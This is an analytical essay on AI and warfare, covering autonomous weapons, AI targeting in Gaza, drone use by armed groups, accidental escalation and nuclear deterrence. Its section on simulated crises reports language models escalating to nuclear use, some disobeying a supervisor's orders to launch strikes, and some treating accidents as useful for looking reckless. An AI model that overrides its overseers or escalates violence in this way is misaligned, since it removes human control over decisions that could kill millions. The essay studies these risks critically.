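Mass killing by hand requires many killers. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated in *The Order of Genocide* (2006) that between 175,000 and 210,000 people took part in the Rwandan genocide. Its organisers had to recruit, threaten or persuade all of them. A government with enough autonomous weapons might need only a few technicians and commanders.

How much protection would be lost by replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons depends on how often people refuse to kill. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning described a German police battalion sent to shoot about 1,500 Jews in the Polish village of Józefów in 1942. The commander offered to excuse anyone who didn't feel up to it. Only about a dozen of nearly 500 men accepted at once, and Browning estimated that 10% to 20% of those assigned to the shooting eventually avoided it. This suggests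 that conscience alone is a weak safeguard. But refusal by a few key people can matter a great deal. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, elite units failed to storm the Russian parliament after their officers objected, and the coup collapsed within days.

Small weapons would also leave buildings, roads and factories intact. That might appeal to an invader who wants a city but not its people, since a nuclear attack would ruin the city too. The limited physical damage could also weaken a barrier against escalation. As Russell notes, the use of even one nuclear bomb is unmistakable, but a drone campaign could grow from ten deaths to a thousand, then a hundred thousand, without crossing any obvious line, so other governments would have no clear moment to intervene. Conventional bombing and massacres can grow gradually too, so this distinguishes autonomous weapons from nuclear ones more than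 from older ways of killing.

In one of the fictional scenarios in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), states program fleets of tens of millions of drones to retaliate automatically, and the fighting escalates until almost everyone is dead. Critch and Tsimerman offer the story as an answer to people who ask how AI could cause human extinction. The story doesn't include an estimate of how likely this is.

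The claim that such attacks would be hard to trace is more convincing for small attacks than for large ones. Anyone can buy a few drones, and wreckage may contain only commercial parts. Killing 100,000 people would require a large stockpile of drones, which few governments or groups could build without suppliers, workers and intelligence agencies noticing. An attacker could try to blame someone else, but there would be few suspects.

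### Precision and the number of targets

The American and British governments have argued in Geneva that autonomy can protect civilians by making attacks more accurate. The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks machines might eventually make better decisions than soldiers. According to Kallenborn's summary, a robot can hold its fire when it is unsure because its own survival matters less, and it won't shoot out of anger or fear. It might also combine information from more sensors than a soldier could.

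Kallenborn doubts that machines will soon have the judgement to tell who is a lawful target. Someone with a rifle may be a farmer, and a wounded soldier is no longer a lawful target. He also doubts that commanders would put expensive robots at much risk to protect civilians. Image recognition has improved since his paper appeared in 2020, but recognising a rifle still doesn't reveal why someone is carrying it.

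A more accurate weapon can still kill more civilians if armed forces use it more often. If an air force carries out 100 strikes that kill an average of four civilians each, 400 die. If better technology reduces the average to one but the air force carries out 1,000 strikes, 1,000 die. The World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016) argues that supporters of autonomy overlook this, and compares them to someone who assumes that armies will use cruise missiles only where they once used spears.

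Israel's war in Gaza is the best-known case of AI being used to find more targets. The Guardian reported in December 2023 on the Gospel, software that recommends buildings to bomb. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, had said his forces used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the software produced 100 in a day during the 2021 war. The military says the Gospel helps it find targets quickly and that people review the software's recommendations.

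Lavender, by contrast, reportedly marked individual people. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published the accounts of six intelligence officers in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases. If that error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The officers also said that in the first weeks of the war, commanders allowed strikes on junior militants, often in their homes, that were expected to kill as many as 15 or 20 civilians. The air force often used unguided bombs for these strikes.

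The Israeli military called Lavender a database and denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether a person was a militant. It said that analysts had to check each target independently and that it did not carry out strikes when it expected excessive harm to civilians. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the military's records.

If the officers are right, AI made it practical to attack thousands of low-ranking people whom analysts would previously not have had time to find. Commanders, not the software, chose the bombs and decided how many civilian deaths were acceptable, so better software might have done little to prevent the deaths of families in the same house as the target. Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 70,000 deaths by the end of 2025, but its total doesn't distinguish civilians from fighters or show how many deaths were due to AI. These systems weren't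 autonomous weapons, but they show that software can expand a bombing campaign even when people approve the attacks.

### Weaker states and armed groups

Cheap weapons can help weaker states defend themselves. *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggests that even aggressive countries will hesitate to attack small ones that can fight back with drones. Kallenborn, however, expects drone swarms to be a poor substitute for nuclear weapons, because an enemy might be able to stop them. Both could be right, since drones can inflict heavy losses on an invader without giving a small country a believable threat to destroy the invader's cities.

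The weapons also reach places where governments have tried to keep them out. Russell cites a 2021 United Nations report saying that Turkish Kargu drones pursued retreating fighters in Libya in 2020, while the country was under a UN arms embargo. The UN experts didn't establish whether the drones chose those targets by themselves.

Armed groups already use simpler drones. Kallenborn notes that Islamic State carried out more than 100 drone attacks in one month during the battle of Mosul. In January 2018, thirteen drones made of plywood and tape attacked two Russian bases in Syria, and Russia said it stopped them all. Kempkey and colleagues cite figures of five drone attacks by Mexican drug cartels in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023.

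They estimate the danger of catastrophic terrorism by multiplying three factors:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

Suppose groups make one attempt every ten years, one attempt in ten succeeds, and a successful attack kills 5,000 people. The expected toll is 0.1 × 0.1 × 5,000, or 50 deaths a year. If all three factors doubled, the toll would be eight times as high, or 400 deaths a year.

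Kempkey and colleagues think that skills learned in war zones will probably make attacks more successful. They expect little effect on severity for now, because fighters have passed on human skills rather than advanced AI. They also think the number of attempts is unlikely to rise, since learning how to attack doesn't give anyone a new reason to do it. The Mexican figures fit this last claim poorly, because attacks rose almost fiftyfold in two years and the cartels' motives are unlikely to have grown as much. Cheap and convenient weapons probably led the cartels to act on motives they already had, although better record-keeping may explain some of the rise.

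The cartel figures are still weak evidence about mass killing. They count attacks, not deaths, and cartels want to frighten rivals and control smuggling routes. Many armed groups depend on local people for recruits, money and shelter, so indiscriminate slaughter would harm the groups themselves. A group without such ties has less reason for restraint, but it also has fewer people to help it buy, store and maintain a large arsenal. Preventing armed groups from acquiring huge numbers of weapons may therefore be more practical than keeping every drone away from them. The World Economic Forum (2022) published a proposal for states to agree on such controls.

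### Why armed groups are harder to deter

Deterrence depends on how much an attacker has to lose and how likely its enemy is to find it. Suppose a government values an attack at 10 but would lose 100 if its enemy identified it and retaliated. If the chance of that is 90%, its expected loss is 90, so it does better not to attack. A group with no territory might have only 20 to lose and a 30% chance of being found. Its expected loss is 6, so it would still expect to gain from an attack it values at 10.

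Such groups have no capital, army bases or power stations to bomb, and their members can hide among people who had no part in the attack. Some leaders want retaliation because civilian deaths help them recruit. Groups that govern territory are easier to threaten. Governments that shelter terrorist groups can be threatened too, but this does not always work. The United States overthrew the Taliban government in 2001 for sheltering al-Qaeda, whose leaders the Taliban had not handed over to avoid an invasion.

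Robert Trager and Dessislava Zagorcheva argued in *Deterring Terrorism* (2006) that governments can also deter a group by threatening its political aims. One of their examples was the Moro Islamic Liberation Front in the Philippines, which wanted self-rule for its region and could lose its chance of getting it by helping international terrorists. This works only with groups whose aims a government could grant or refuse. Against other groups, governments have to rely mainly on keeping large stockpiles out of their hands and making attacks likely to fail.

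### How smaller wars could draw in great powers

To estimate the danger that a smaller war becomes one between great powers, Kempkey and colleagues similarly multiply the number of smaller wars by the share in which great powers support opposing sides, the share of those that create serious pressure to escalate, and the chance that attempts to calm the crisis fail.

Suppose 20 smaller wars begin in a decade, great powers take opposing sides in four of them, and one of those four leads to a dangerous confrontation. If diplomacy fails 5% of the time, the expected number of great-power wars is 0.05 per decade. If it fails 10% of the time, that number doubles, even though the smaller wars are no more common. The failure rate of diplomacy is therefore very important, and it is the hardest of these factors to measure.

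During the Cold War, the superpowers supported opposing sides in dozens of conflicts without fighting each other directly. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this to leaders having hours to make decisions, working lines of communication, and enough distance from their allies to hold back. They fear that autonomous weapons and faked videos will leave leaders with less time and worse information. But cheap drones might let a great power help an ally without sending troops.

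The Cold War record is less reassuring if China counts as a great power, and the Correlates of War project classes it as a major power from 1950. The Korean War began between two small states but drew in American and Chinese armies, which fought each other for more than two and a half years.

Kempkey and colleagues see similar dangers today in the South China Sea, where a clash between Chinese and Philippine ships could bring in the United States under its defence treaty with the Philippines. They also claim that India and Pakistan now have great powers on opposing sides for the first time, but in the war of 1971 the Soviet Union supported India, while the United States supported Pakistan and sent an aircraft carrier towards the Bay of Bengal. The war ended after 13 days without a clash between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that AI will probably make this kind of escalation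 somewhat more likely, but that the increase may be small.

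## Whether automated systems could start or widen a war by accident

When great powers support opposite sides in a small war, peace between them depends on someone calming each crisis in time. Automated systems could make this harder by acting before any leader makes a decision. Inadvertent escalation occurs when a war starts or widens through acts that nobody meant to have that effect. The acts themselves can be deliberate, as when an officer orders a single missile launch without intending to start a war.

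Automation could start or widen a war by accident in three ways. A system can make an error, such as mistaking an airliner for a bomber. Two systems that both work as designed can react to each other faster than people can intervene, which Paul Scharre calls a "flash war". Or a person can trust a wrong recommendation and order an attack, which a ban on autonomous weapons would not prevent. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, similarly distinguish automated self-defence, in which a machine in effect starts the fighting, from software that only advises the people who decide.

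### An imagined incident at a border

Suppose states A and B both patrol a disputed border with drones, and neither wants a war.

| Time | What happens | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00:00 | Jamming confuses one of A's surveillance drones, which crosses the border | A's operator, unless that person is watching forty drones at once |
| 02:00:20 | B's air defence software wrongly classifies the drone as armed and shoots it down | B's supervisor, who has ten seconds to cancel the launch |
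| 02:00:35 | A's armed drones, programmed to hit any launcher that fires on the patrol, destroy the launcher and kill three soldiers | Nobody at the time, only the commander who approved the rule weeks earlier |
| 02:02 | B's warning software takes this for the start of an invasion and recommends a missile strike on A's drone base | B's general, who can wait, look for other evidence or refuse |
| 02:15 | B's missiles kill 40 people at the base | A's leaders, who can telephone B before they respond |

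The drone's wrong turn and the wrong classification are errors. The launcher's destruction is a reaction between two machines, both following their rules. What happens next depends on how far B's general trusts the software.

Suppose the operator, the supervisor, the general and A's leaders each have an 80% chance of stopping the incident. All four fail 0.16% (0.2⁴) of the time. If software replaces the operator and the supervisor, only the general and A's leaders can stop the incident, and it leads to war 4% (0.2²) of the time, which is 25 times as often. This calculation assumes that the four people fail independently. If the general sees only the same wrong classification that misled the supervisor, his judgement adds much less protection than calculated.

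### The flash crash and the flash war

The idea of a flash war comes from the stock market. According to American regulators, a large fund used an algorithm to sell $4.1 billion of futures contracts on 6 May 2010. The algorithm set its pace by the volume of trading and ignored the price. High-frequency trading programs passed the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume and made the algorithm sell faster. The Dow Jones index fell by about 9% at its lowest point, mostly within minutes. Then an automatic rule at the Chicago exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. The exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices.

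Each program had done roughly what its designers intended. Scharre told Rodriguez that war has no equivalent of the rule that paused trading. Nobody can undo an attack afterwards either.

Fast replies alone don't make a conflict escalate. Suppose each side answers an attack with one that is *r* times as strong. If *r* is 0.8, the twentieth reply is only about 1% as strong as the original attack, and the fighting dies out. If *r* is 1.2, the twentieth reply is about 38 times as strong as the original attack. Machines that reply every two seconds would reach that level in 40 seconds. If a person took ten minutes to approve each reply, reaching it would take more than three hours, and the leaders would have time to find out and stop.

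Armed forces could therefore reduce the danger by programming their weapons to respond with slightly less force than they receive. That requires the software to judge the other side's attack correctly, and governments may dislike a rule that looks weak. In Critch and Tsimerman's fictional war, leaders tighten their automatic rules during negotiations to appear tough, and then can't relax them without seeming to back down.

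Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer made the best-known case that automated systems could start or widen a war by accident in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). They imagined two swarms of autonomous weapons operating close together during a crisis. Each swarm would have to react within seconds, because the other could destroy it by firing first. Nobody could test beforehand how the two would interact, since neither side would give an enemy its software. If a sensor misidentified reflected sunlight as a rocket's flame, the swarms might start a battle. Altmann and Sauer concluded that states should ban such weapons before they spread.

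It is hard to dispute that neither side can test the two systems together, but the assumption that the swarms will be close together is less certain. A small drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs six minutes to cover ten kilometres, so rivals that keep their machines apart give people some time to react. Keeping them apart is harder over a narrow strait, and distance does not help in cyberspace, where Scharre expects automation to advance fastest. Erskine and Miller also give automated responses to cyber attacks as an example of how a machine could start a conflict.

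Michael Horowitz's *When Speed Kills* (2019) focuses more on how people react to fast weapons. A government that expects to lose very quickly has a stronger reason to attack first, even if every machine works perfectly. In his 2026 article, Horowitz adds that the same fear could lead nuclear powers to plan to launch as soon as their sensors indicate an attack, or to authorize junior commanders in advance to launch. Because these reactions depend on how fast governments believe war has become, exaggerated claims about AI could also be dangerous.

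### What the Petrov case shows

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's Oko early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He reasoned that the United States would not begin a nuclear war with only five missiles. Investigators later found that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm.

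The case shows that a warning system can report an attack that isn't happening, and that a person can catch the mistake by using knowledge the system lacks. It is much weaker evidence for the claim, in the introduction to Rodriguez's interview, that reporting the attack would almost certainly have led to retaliation. Petrov could not launch anything himself. His superiors would have had to believe the warning although ground radar showed no missiles, and then convince the country's leaders. His decision also doesn't show how often other officers would have made the same one. Oko did not use machine learning, so the incident is not direct evidence of whether AI would do better or worse.

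There was also a statistical reason to doubt the alarm. Suppose the chance of a surprise nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million. If a system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm once every 1,000 days, about one in 1,000 of its alarms will be real. Even if engineers make false alarms a hundred times rarer, an alarm will still be ten times as likely to be false as real. False alarms would then come only once in 274 years on average, so an officer who had never seen one might well believe the first.

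Automation bias is the tendency to trust and follow what a computer recommends. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed problems that it failed to mention. Some also followed its wrong advice when other instruments, which they knew to be completely reliable, contradicted it. Short deadlines leave even less time to check a recommendation, and analysts in Gaza reportedly had 20 seconds per target. Erskine and Miller fear that language models will make the problem worse, because officials may mistake fluent text for careful reasoning.

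People also make fatal mistakes when their equipment gives them correct information. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. In January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at American bases in Iraq, an Iranian missile crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing 176 people. Iran's investigators said the crew had misaligned its radar, failed to reach its commanders and fired without permission. Software that compared the aircraft's path with civilian flight data might have prevented either disaster. Neither led to a wider war, so even a terrible error in a tense period doesn't necessarily cause escalation.

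### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how AI behaves in a crisis by having language models play governments. In an early experiment, published in 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues used five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. In each game, copies of one model ran eight invented countries for 14 turns and chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. Each model played ten games in each of three scenarios, making 150 games across the five models.

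*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises the results of an experiment by Rivera and colleagues. All five models escalated at first, but peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and violent or nuclear actions were rare. The experiment had no human players for comparison, and companies have long since replaced the models. The paper also describes a 2025 experiment with 12 newer models, including o1 and Claude 3.5. Some of them disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes, and models with better reasoning were not safer.

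In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared how 214 national security experts and language models responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models agreed with the experts on many choices but could be more aggressive, and the models' answers shifted with changes to the scenario. The scenario had no nuclear option, so the study can't show whether people would have been more reluctant than the models to use nuclear weapons.

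In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) ran 21 games between three more recent models. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself. Both sides first announced what they intended to do, truthfully or not, then chose at the same time from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The games lasted 329 turns in total.

| Model | Reached the level of nuclear use | Threatened cities or went further | Ended in all-out nuclear attack |
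|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages are shares of the 14 times each model played a side. At least one side reached the level of nuclear use in 95% of the games. The 95% figure may overstate actual use, because Payne counted every option above the first nuclear strike, including two that are threats. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only a quarter of the time.

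Payne also built accidents into the game. Any nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side that took the action was told that the escalation was accidental. Accidents occurred in 86% of games and caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out attacks. In one, the model had chosen several limited strikes on military targets, and the accident turned them into an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Some models' reasoning treated an accident as useful because it made them look reckless. A real government might also see an advantage in looking reckless and not admit its mistake.

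The rules of the game encouraged escalation. The side that acted more forcefully gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. Threats against cities counted for much less until someone had used a nuclear weapon, which gave players a reason to use one. One scenario stated that whoever struck first would probably survive and that not striking first meant "certain destruction". GPT-5.2 reached the level of nuclear use in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight appearances with one, but the scenarios with deadlines also described more desperate situations. Payne did not test human players, who might also have escalated under these rules.

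Later experiments suggest that the results depend heavily on the set-up. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisers to a nuclear power facing a defenceless enemy. In each run, the model made a single choice on a scale from 0 (do nothing) to 10 (a nuclear launch). Touchent ran every combination of model, scenario and language 30 times, for a total of 3,240 runs. The instructions described an academic game, stated that the country's leaders expected to win, and never mentioned civilians. Even when the country was already winning and gained nothing by launching, four of the nine models recommended a launch in every English run, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

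Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended that needless launch in 40% of English runs and no Japanese runs. Adding an instruction to reason in English raised its rate from 40% to 93%, so a single sentence in the prompt could change the nuclear advice a government receives.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested eight AI models on 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. They varied the country and wording and asked each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model could recommend doing nothing, threatening force or using force, and the force could be conventional or nuclear. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers but threatening to use them in 8% to 22%.

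The same model often gave different answers to the same question. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not others. Nuclear recommendations were about three times as common when the model was advising North Korea as when it was advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some differences between countries could reflect their real policies. They had no human answers to compare with the models' answers.

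### Whether these games predict how states would behave

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these experiments. It recommended a nuclear launch in every English run of Touchent's game, reached the level of nuclear use in nine of the 14 times it played Payne's, and recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues' escalation questions. A single figure for how willing a model is to start a nuclear war would therefore mean very little. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) found that models' behaviour also varied with the setup in a game without nuclear weapons, where all eight models escalated more when the instructions emphasised coercion.

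People's answers about imaginary wars also differ from what leaders have done. In a survey published by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino in 2017, nearly 60% of Americans approved of a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians to avoid losing 20,000 American soldiers. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Officials who play war games seem more cautious than the public. Reid Pauly studied records of American government games from 1958 to 1972 and found that the players were usually reluctant to use nuclear weapons. The models in Payne's games look aggressive by comparison, though those games had different rules.

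Using a language model as an adviser also differs from making it the head of government in a game. The adviser might summarise intelligence or list options, and the state using it may have adapted it for that work. A president can ignore its advice, consult generals and allies, or wait a day before acting. None of the experiments measured how often real officials would accept a model's advice, so we can't infer from them how much such advisers would change the chance of war.

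They do give good reason not to rely on one answer from one model. A staff officer who asked only once could get a recommendation to threaten nuclear use that the model would not have repeated if asked again. Jensen and colleagues also worry that models that suggest nuclear threats so readily could make such threats seem normal. A list of options can influence a leader's decision even when the leader rejects the recommended one.

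### Reasons to expect restraint

RAND researchers thought six routes to war, including accidents and bad advice, were unlikely to cause a major conflict directly. In a 1995 article, Dan Reiter found that only three of the 67 wars between states since 1816 began because one side feared an imminent attack and struck first. This gives the RAND view some support, since there should have been more such wars if false alarms and hasty reactions often caused them. But nearly all of the 67 wars happened before computers could fire weapons.

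Horowitz argues that leaders and armed forces both have reason to test automated systems carefully and keep people in charge, because leaders want to keep control over escalation and armed forces want weapons that work. The argument is strong for nuclear weapons, where one mistake could destroy the country that made it, but weaker for cheap border drones, which an army might buy by the thousand and update in a hurry during a war.

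Lin-Greenberg's wargames suggest that losing a machine is easier to forgive than losing a crew. Statements from both sides after Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone in June 2019 support this. President Trump said it would have made a big difference if someone had been on board. An Iranian commander said his forces had chosen not to shoot at an American patrol aircraft flying nearby with about 35 people on board. If that is true, both sides treated the drone differently from an aircraft with a crew. The United States responded with a cyber attack. That December, by contrast, a rocket attack in Iraq that Washington blamed on an Iranian-backed militia killed an American contractor, and within a week the United States had killed Iran's most powerful general, Qassem Soleimani.

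The comparison isn't perfect, because tension had grown in the meantime and protesters had attacked the American embassy in Baghdad. But other cases suggest the same thing. In March 2023 a Russian fighter collided with an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and the United States protested and kept flying. In the imagined border incident, the loss of A's drone would probably have had little effect if A's other drones had not been programmed to kill the crew that shot it down.

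Automation can also give leaders more time. A nuclear missile takes roughly 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia. If software cut the time needed to confirm an enemy launch from five minutes to one, leaders would have four more minutes to think, which Horowitz considers a possible benefit. The gain would disappear if the rival fielded faster missiles, or if officials used the time to prepare an earlier launch of their own.

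Automated defences can give a government more than a few minutes to decide how to respond to an attack. In April 2024 Iran launched over 300 drones and missiles at Israel, which shot down nearly all of them with help from its allies. Few people were hurt, so Israel's leaders could wait five days and then carry out a small strike. Hundreds of Israeli deaths would have put them under far more pressure to start a larger war.

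### Promises and crisis channels

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, all nine nuclear powers except Israel and North Korea have now made some form of this promise. The promise rules out letting a machine decide to retaliate, but it doesn't cover the software that detects missiles or advises leaders, so a president could keep the promise and still order a launch because of a computer's false warning.

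Horowitz reports that 60 countries support a broader American-led declaration on responsible military AI, but it isn't binding. He proposes an agreement on autonomous incidents, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. That agreement set rules for how ships and aircraft should behave near each other, and the two navies met every year to discuss dangerous encounters. Under a new version, governments could meet regularly to share information about autonomous systems. They could also agree how far apart their drones should stay, which would address the danger that worried Altmann and Sauer without requiring anyone to reveal software.

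The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. Such a channel helps only if both sides answer, and in February 2023 China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed American territory.

The newest channel between the United States and China is for AI incidents. Washington announced it on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, along with a regular dialogue on advanced AI, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November. The channel is too new to have been tested in a crisis. It could not have stopped the machines in the imagined border incident, which exchanged fire within 15 seconds,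 but B's general could have used it to ask what had happened before launching his missiles.

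## Whether nuclear deterrence survives AI

Governments use crisis channels because they fear where a crisis could lead. Between nuclear powers, much of that fear comes from each side's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a surprise attack. If AI took this ability away from one side, the other might believe it could win a nuclear war.

### Why mutual vulnerability produces a stalemate

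If two rivals can each destroy the other's cities even after a surprise attack, neither can make itself safe by attacking first. They also don't have to launch in a hurry, because enough of their weapons will survive if they wait. The American strategist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army.

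James Fearon argues in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues that nuclear weapons make North Korea, for example, quite secure against invasion, even though its population is about 7% of America's and its economy is tiny. The United States has thousands more warheads, but they hardly change this. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace agreed with Fearon that between nuclear powers, the "balance of nerves" matters more than the balance of power.

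Optimistic forecasts about AI and war rely heavily on this deterrent stalemate, because a battlefield stalemate like Ukraine's doesn't keep the death toll low. Nuclear deterrence was one of the main reasons Burdette and his RAND colleagues thought AI was unlikely to cause a major war.

### Small wars under a nuclear deadlock

If neither side would start a nuclear war over a minor dispute, one of them may feel free to start a small conventional war. Political scientists call this the stability-instability paradox and usually credit it to a 1965 essay by Glenn Snyder. The standard example is the 1999 Kargil War. A year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops occupied mountain positions on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir. The two armies fought for about two months, but India kept its ground forces on its own side of the line.

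The political scientist S. Paul Kapur argues instead that Pakistan dared to attack at Kargil because the real possibility of nuclear escalation discouraged India from a large counter-attack and drew in foreign mediators. On this view, making the nuclear balance safer would reduce small wars, whereas the stability-instability paradox predicts that it would encourage them.

Statistical evidence hasn't settled whether nuclear weapons prevent war. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller, in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), found that pairs of nuclear powers were not significantly less likely to go to war than other pairs of states, nor significantly more likely to have smaller clashes. There have been few pairs of nuclear powers, so the study could have missed a real effect in either direction.

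AI gives nuclear powers more ways to fight on a small scale. Fearon expects that an army with better AI might take marginal territory from a nuclear-armed rival, but not the rival's capital. Small wars can also endanger the weapons the stalemate depends on. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that India attacked infrastructure connected with nuclear weapons during its 2025 conflict with Pakistan.

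### How AI could find launchers and submarines

Nuclear powers protect their weapons in different ways. The United States spreads its weapons across underground silos, submarines and bombers. Britain relies entirely on submarines. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which can hide in tunnels or under netting and move at night. Trucks and submarines are harder to target than silos, because an attacker already knows where the silos are.

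AI could help find mobile missile launchers by searching satellite images and intercepted signals that human analysts have no time to examine. Developers could train it on pictures of launchers from military parades. A quicker search also reduces the area that an attacker has to bombard. If 30 minutes pass between the last sighting and the explosion, a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If only 10 minutes pass, the area is about 140 square kilometres.

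To find submarines, AI could combine data from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellite radar that might pick up a faint wake on the surface. Horowitz adds that sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect passing submarines. The US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines there for parts of the Cold War, partly because the submarines were noisy.

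The open ocean is much harder to search. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, and only low-frequency sound travels far. Currents and temperature distort the sound, and merchant ships add noise. Suppose an attacker divides an ocean into 10,000 patches, ten of which contain a submarine. If its sensors detect 95% of the submarines and give a false alarm in 1% of the empty patches, it would get about 100 false contacts and nine or ten real ones. It would then have to track every contact with underwater drones, most of which can't stay at sea for long.

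These fears predate today's AI models. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) drew on workshops with experts in AI and nuclear policy. In a summary titled *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, Lohn and Geist (2018) argued that AI could make nuclear war more likely without controlling a weapon, because governments might fear that a rival could find their missiles and submarines. They considered reliable AI advice in a nuclear crisis a distant prospect. American forces have since reportedly used a language model to help plan strikes on Iran, but that doesn't show that AI advice would be reliable in a nuclear crisis. There is still no public evidence that any country can track all of a major rival's mobile weapons.

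### An attack on 100 launchers

Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers, each with one single-warhead missile, and an attacker tries to destroy them all at once. If the attacker destroys each launcher independently with probability *p*, an average of 100(1 − *p*) survive, and the chance that none survives is *p*¹⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
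|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

Suppose an attacker must destroy 100 launchers, and the outcome of each strike is independent. Raising the chance of destroying each launcher from 95% to 99% makes destroying all of them about 60 times as likely. Even at 99%, at least one launcher is more likely than not to survive. If a government thinks that losing a city would be 20 times as bad as disarming its rival would be good, it needs to be at least 95% sure that no launcher will survive. That requires about a 99.95% chance of destroying each one.

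The table assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others', but a single trick or satellite failure could save many at once. Suppose there is a 98% chance that the attacker's tracking works perfectly and destroys all 100 launchers, and a 2% chance that the defender has found a way to fool it, so 50 survive. Each launcher's chance of destruction is still 99%, and the average number of survivors is still one, but the chance that none survives rises from 37% to 98%. Failures that affect many launchers together can make an attack more tempting, although a failed attack would leave far more launchers able to retaliate. An attacker that had never used its system in a war would have no good way to know whether the chance of such a failure was 2% or 20%.

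Strategists disagree about the value of destroying most, but not all, of a rival's nuclear weapons. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would mean little, because the remaining 10% could still devastate the United States. American policy has long aimed at "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Supporters argue that the ability to limit damage makes American threats more believable. But it could also make an American president more willing to take risks, which would give rivals more reason to fear an attack.

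### What missile defence adds

Missile defence could stop some of the weapons that survive. In the example, a 95% effective attack leaves each launcher with a 5% chance of surviving. If defences stop 80% of the missiles that surviving launchers fire, each launcher has a 1% chance of surviving and hitting its target. The chance that no missile gets through is therefore 37%, the same as the chance that a 99% effective attack destroys every launcher.

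Achieving 80% against a major power would be very difficult. Long-range missiles travel at about 20 times the speed of sound, and a defence has less than half an hour to detect, track and hit them. Above the atmosphere, there is no air to slow a light decoy, so it follows the same path as a heavy warhead. AI could look for small differences in heat or radar reflections, but a rival can disguise them and stage misleading missile tests to corrupt the data the software learns from. Winter-Levy mentioned that an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's could cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years.

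A state that can't get its missiles through can deliver nuclear weapons in other ways. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean, though Horowitz notes disagreement about how close it is to deployment. Fearon suggests that a desperate state might smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's cities, much as Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. The hidden bombs might restore the threat of retaliation, but they would be difficult to guard, and the discovery of one could start a war.

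### Decoys, deception and the lack of a rehearsal

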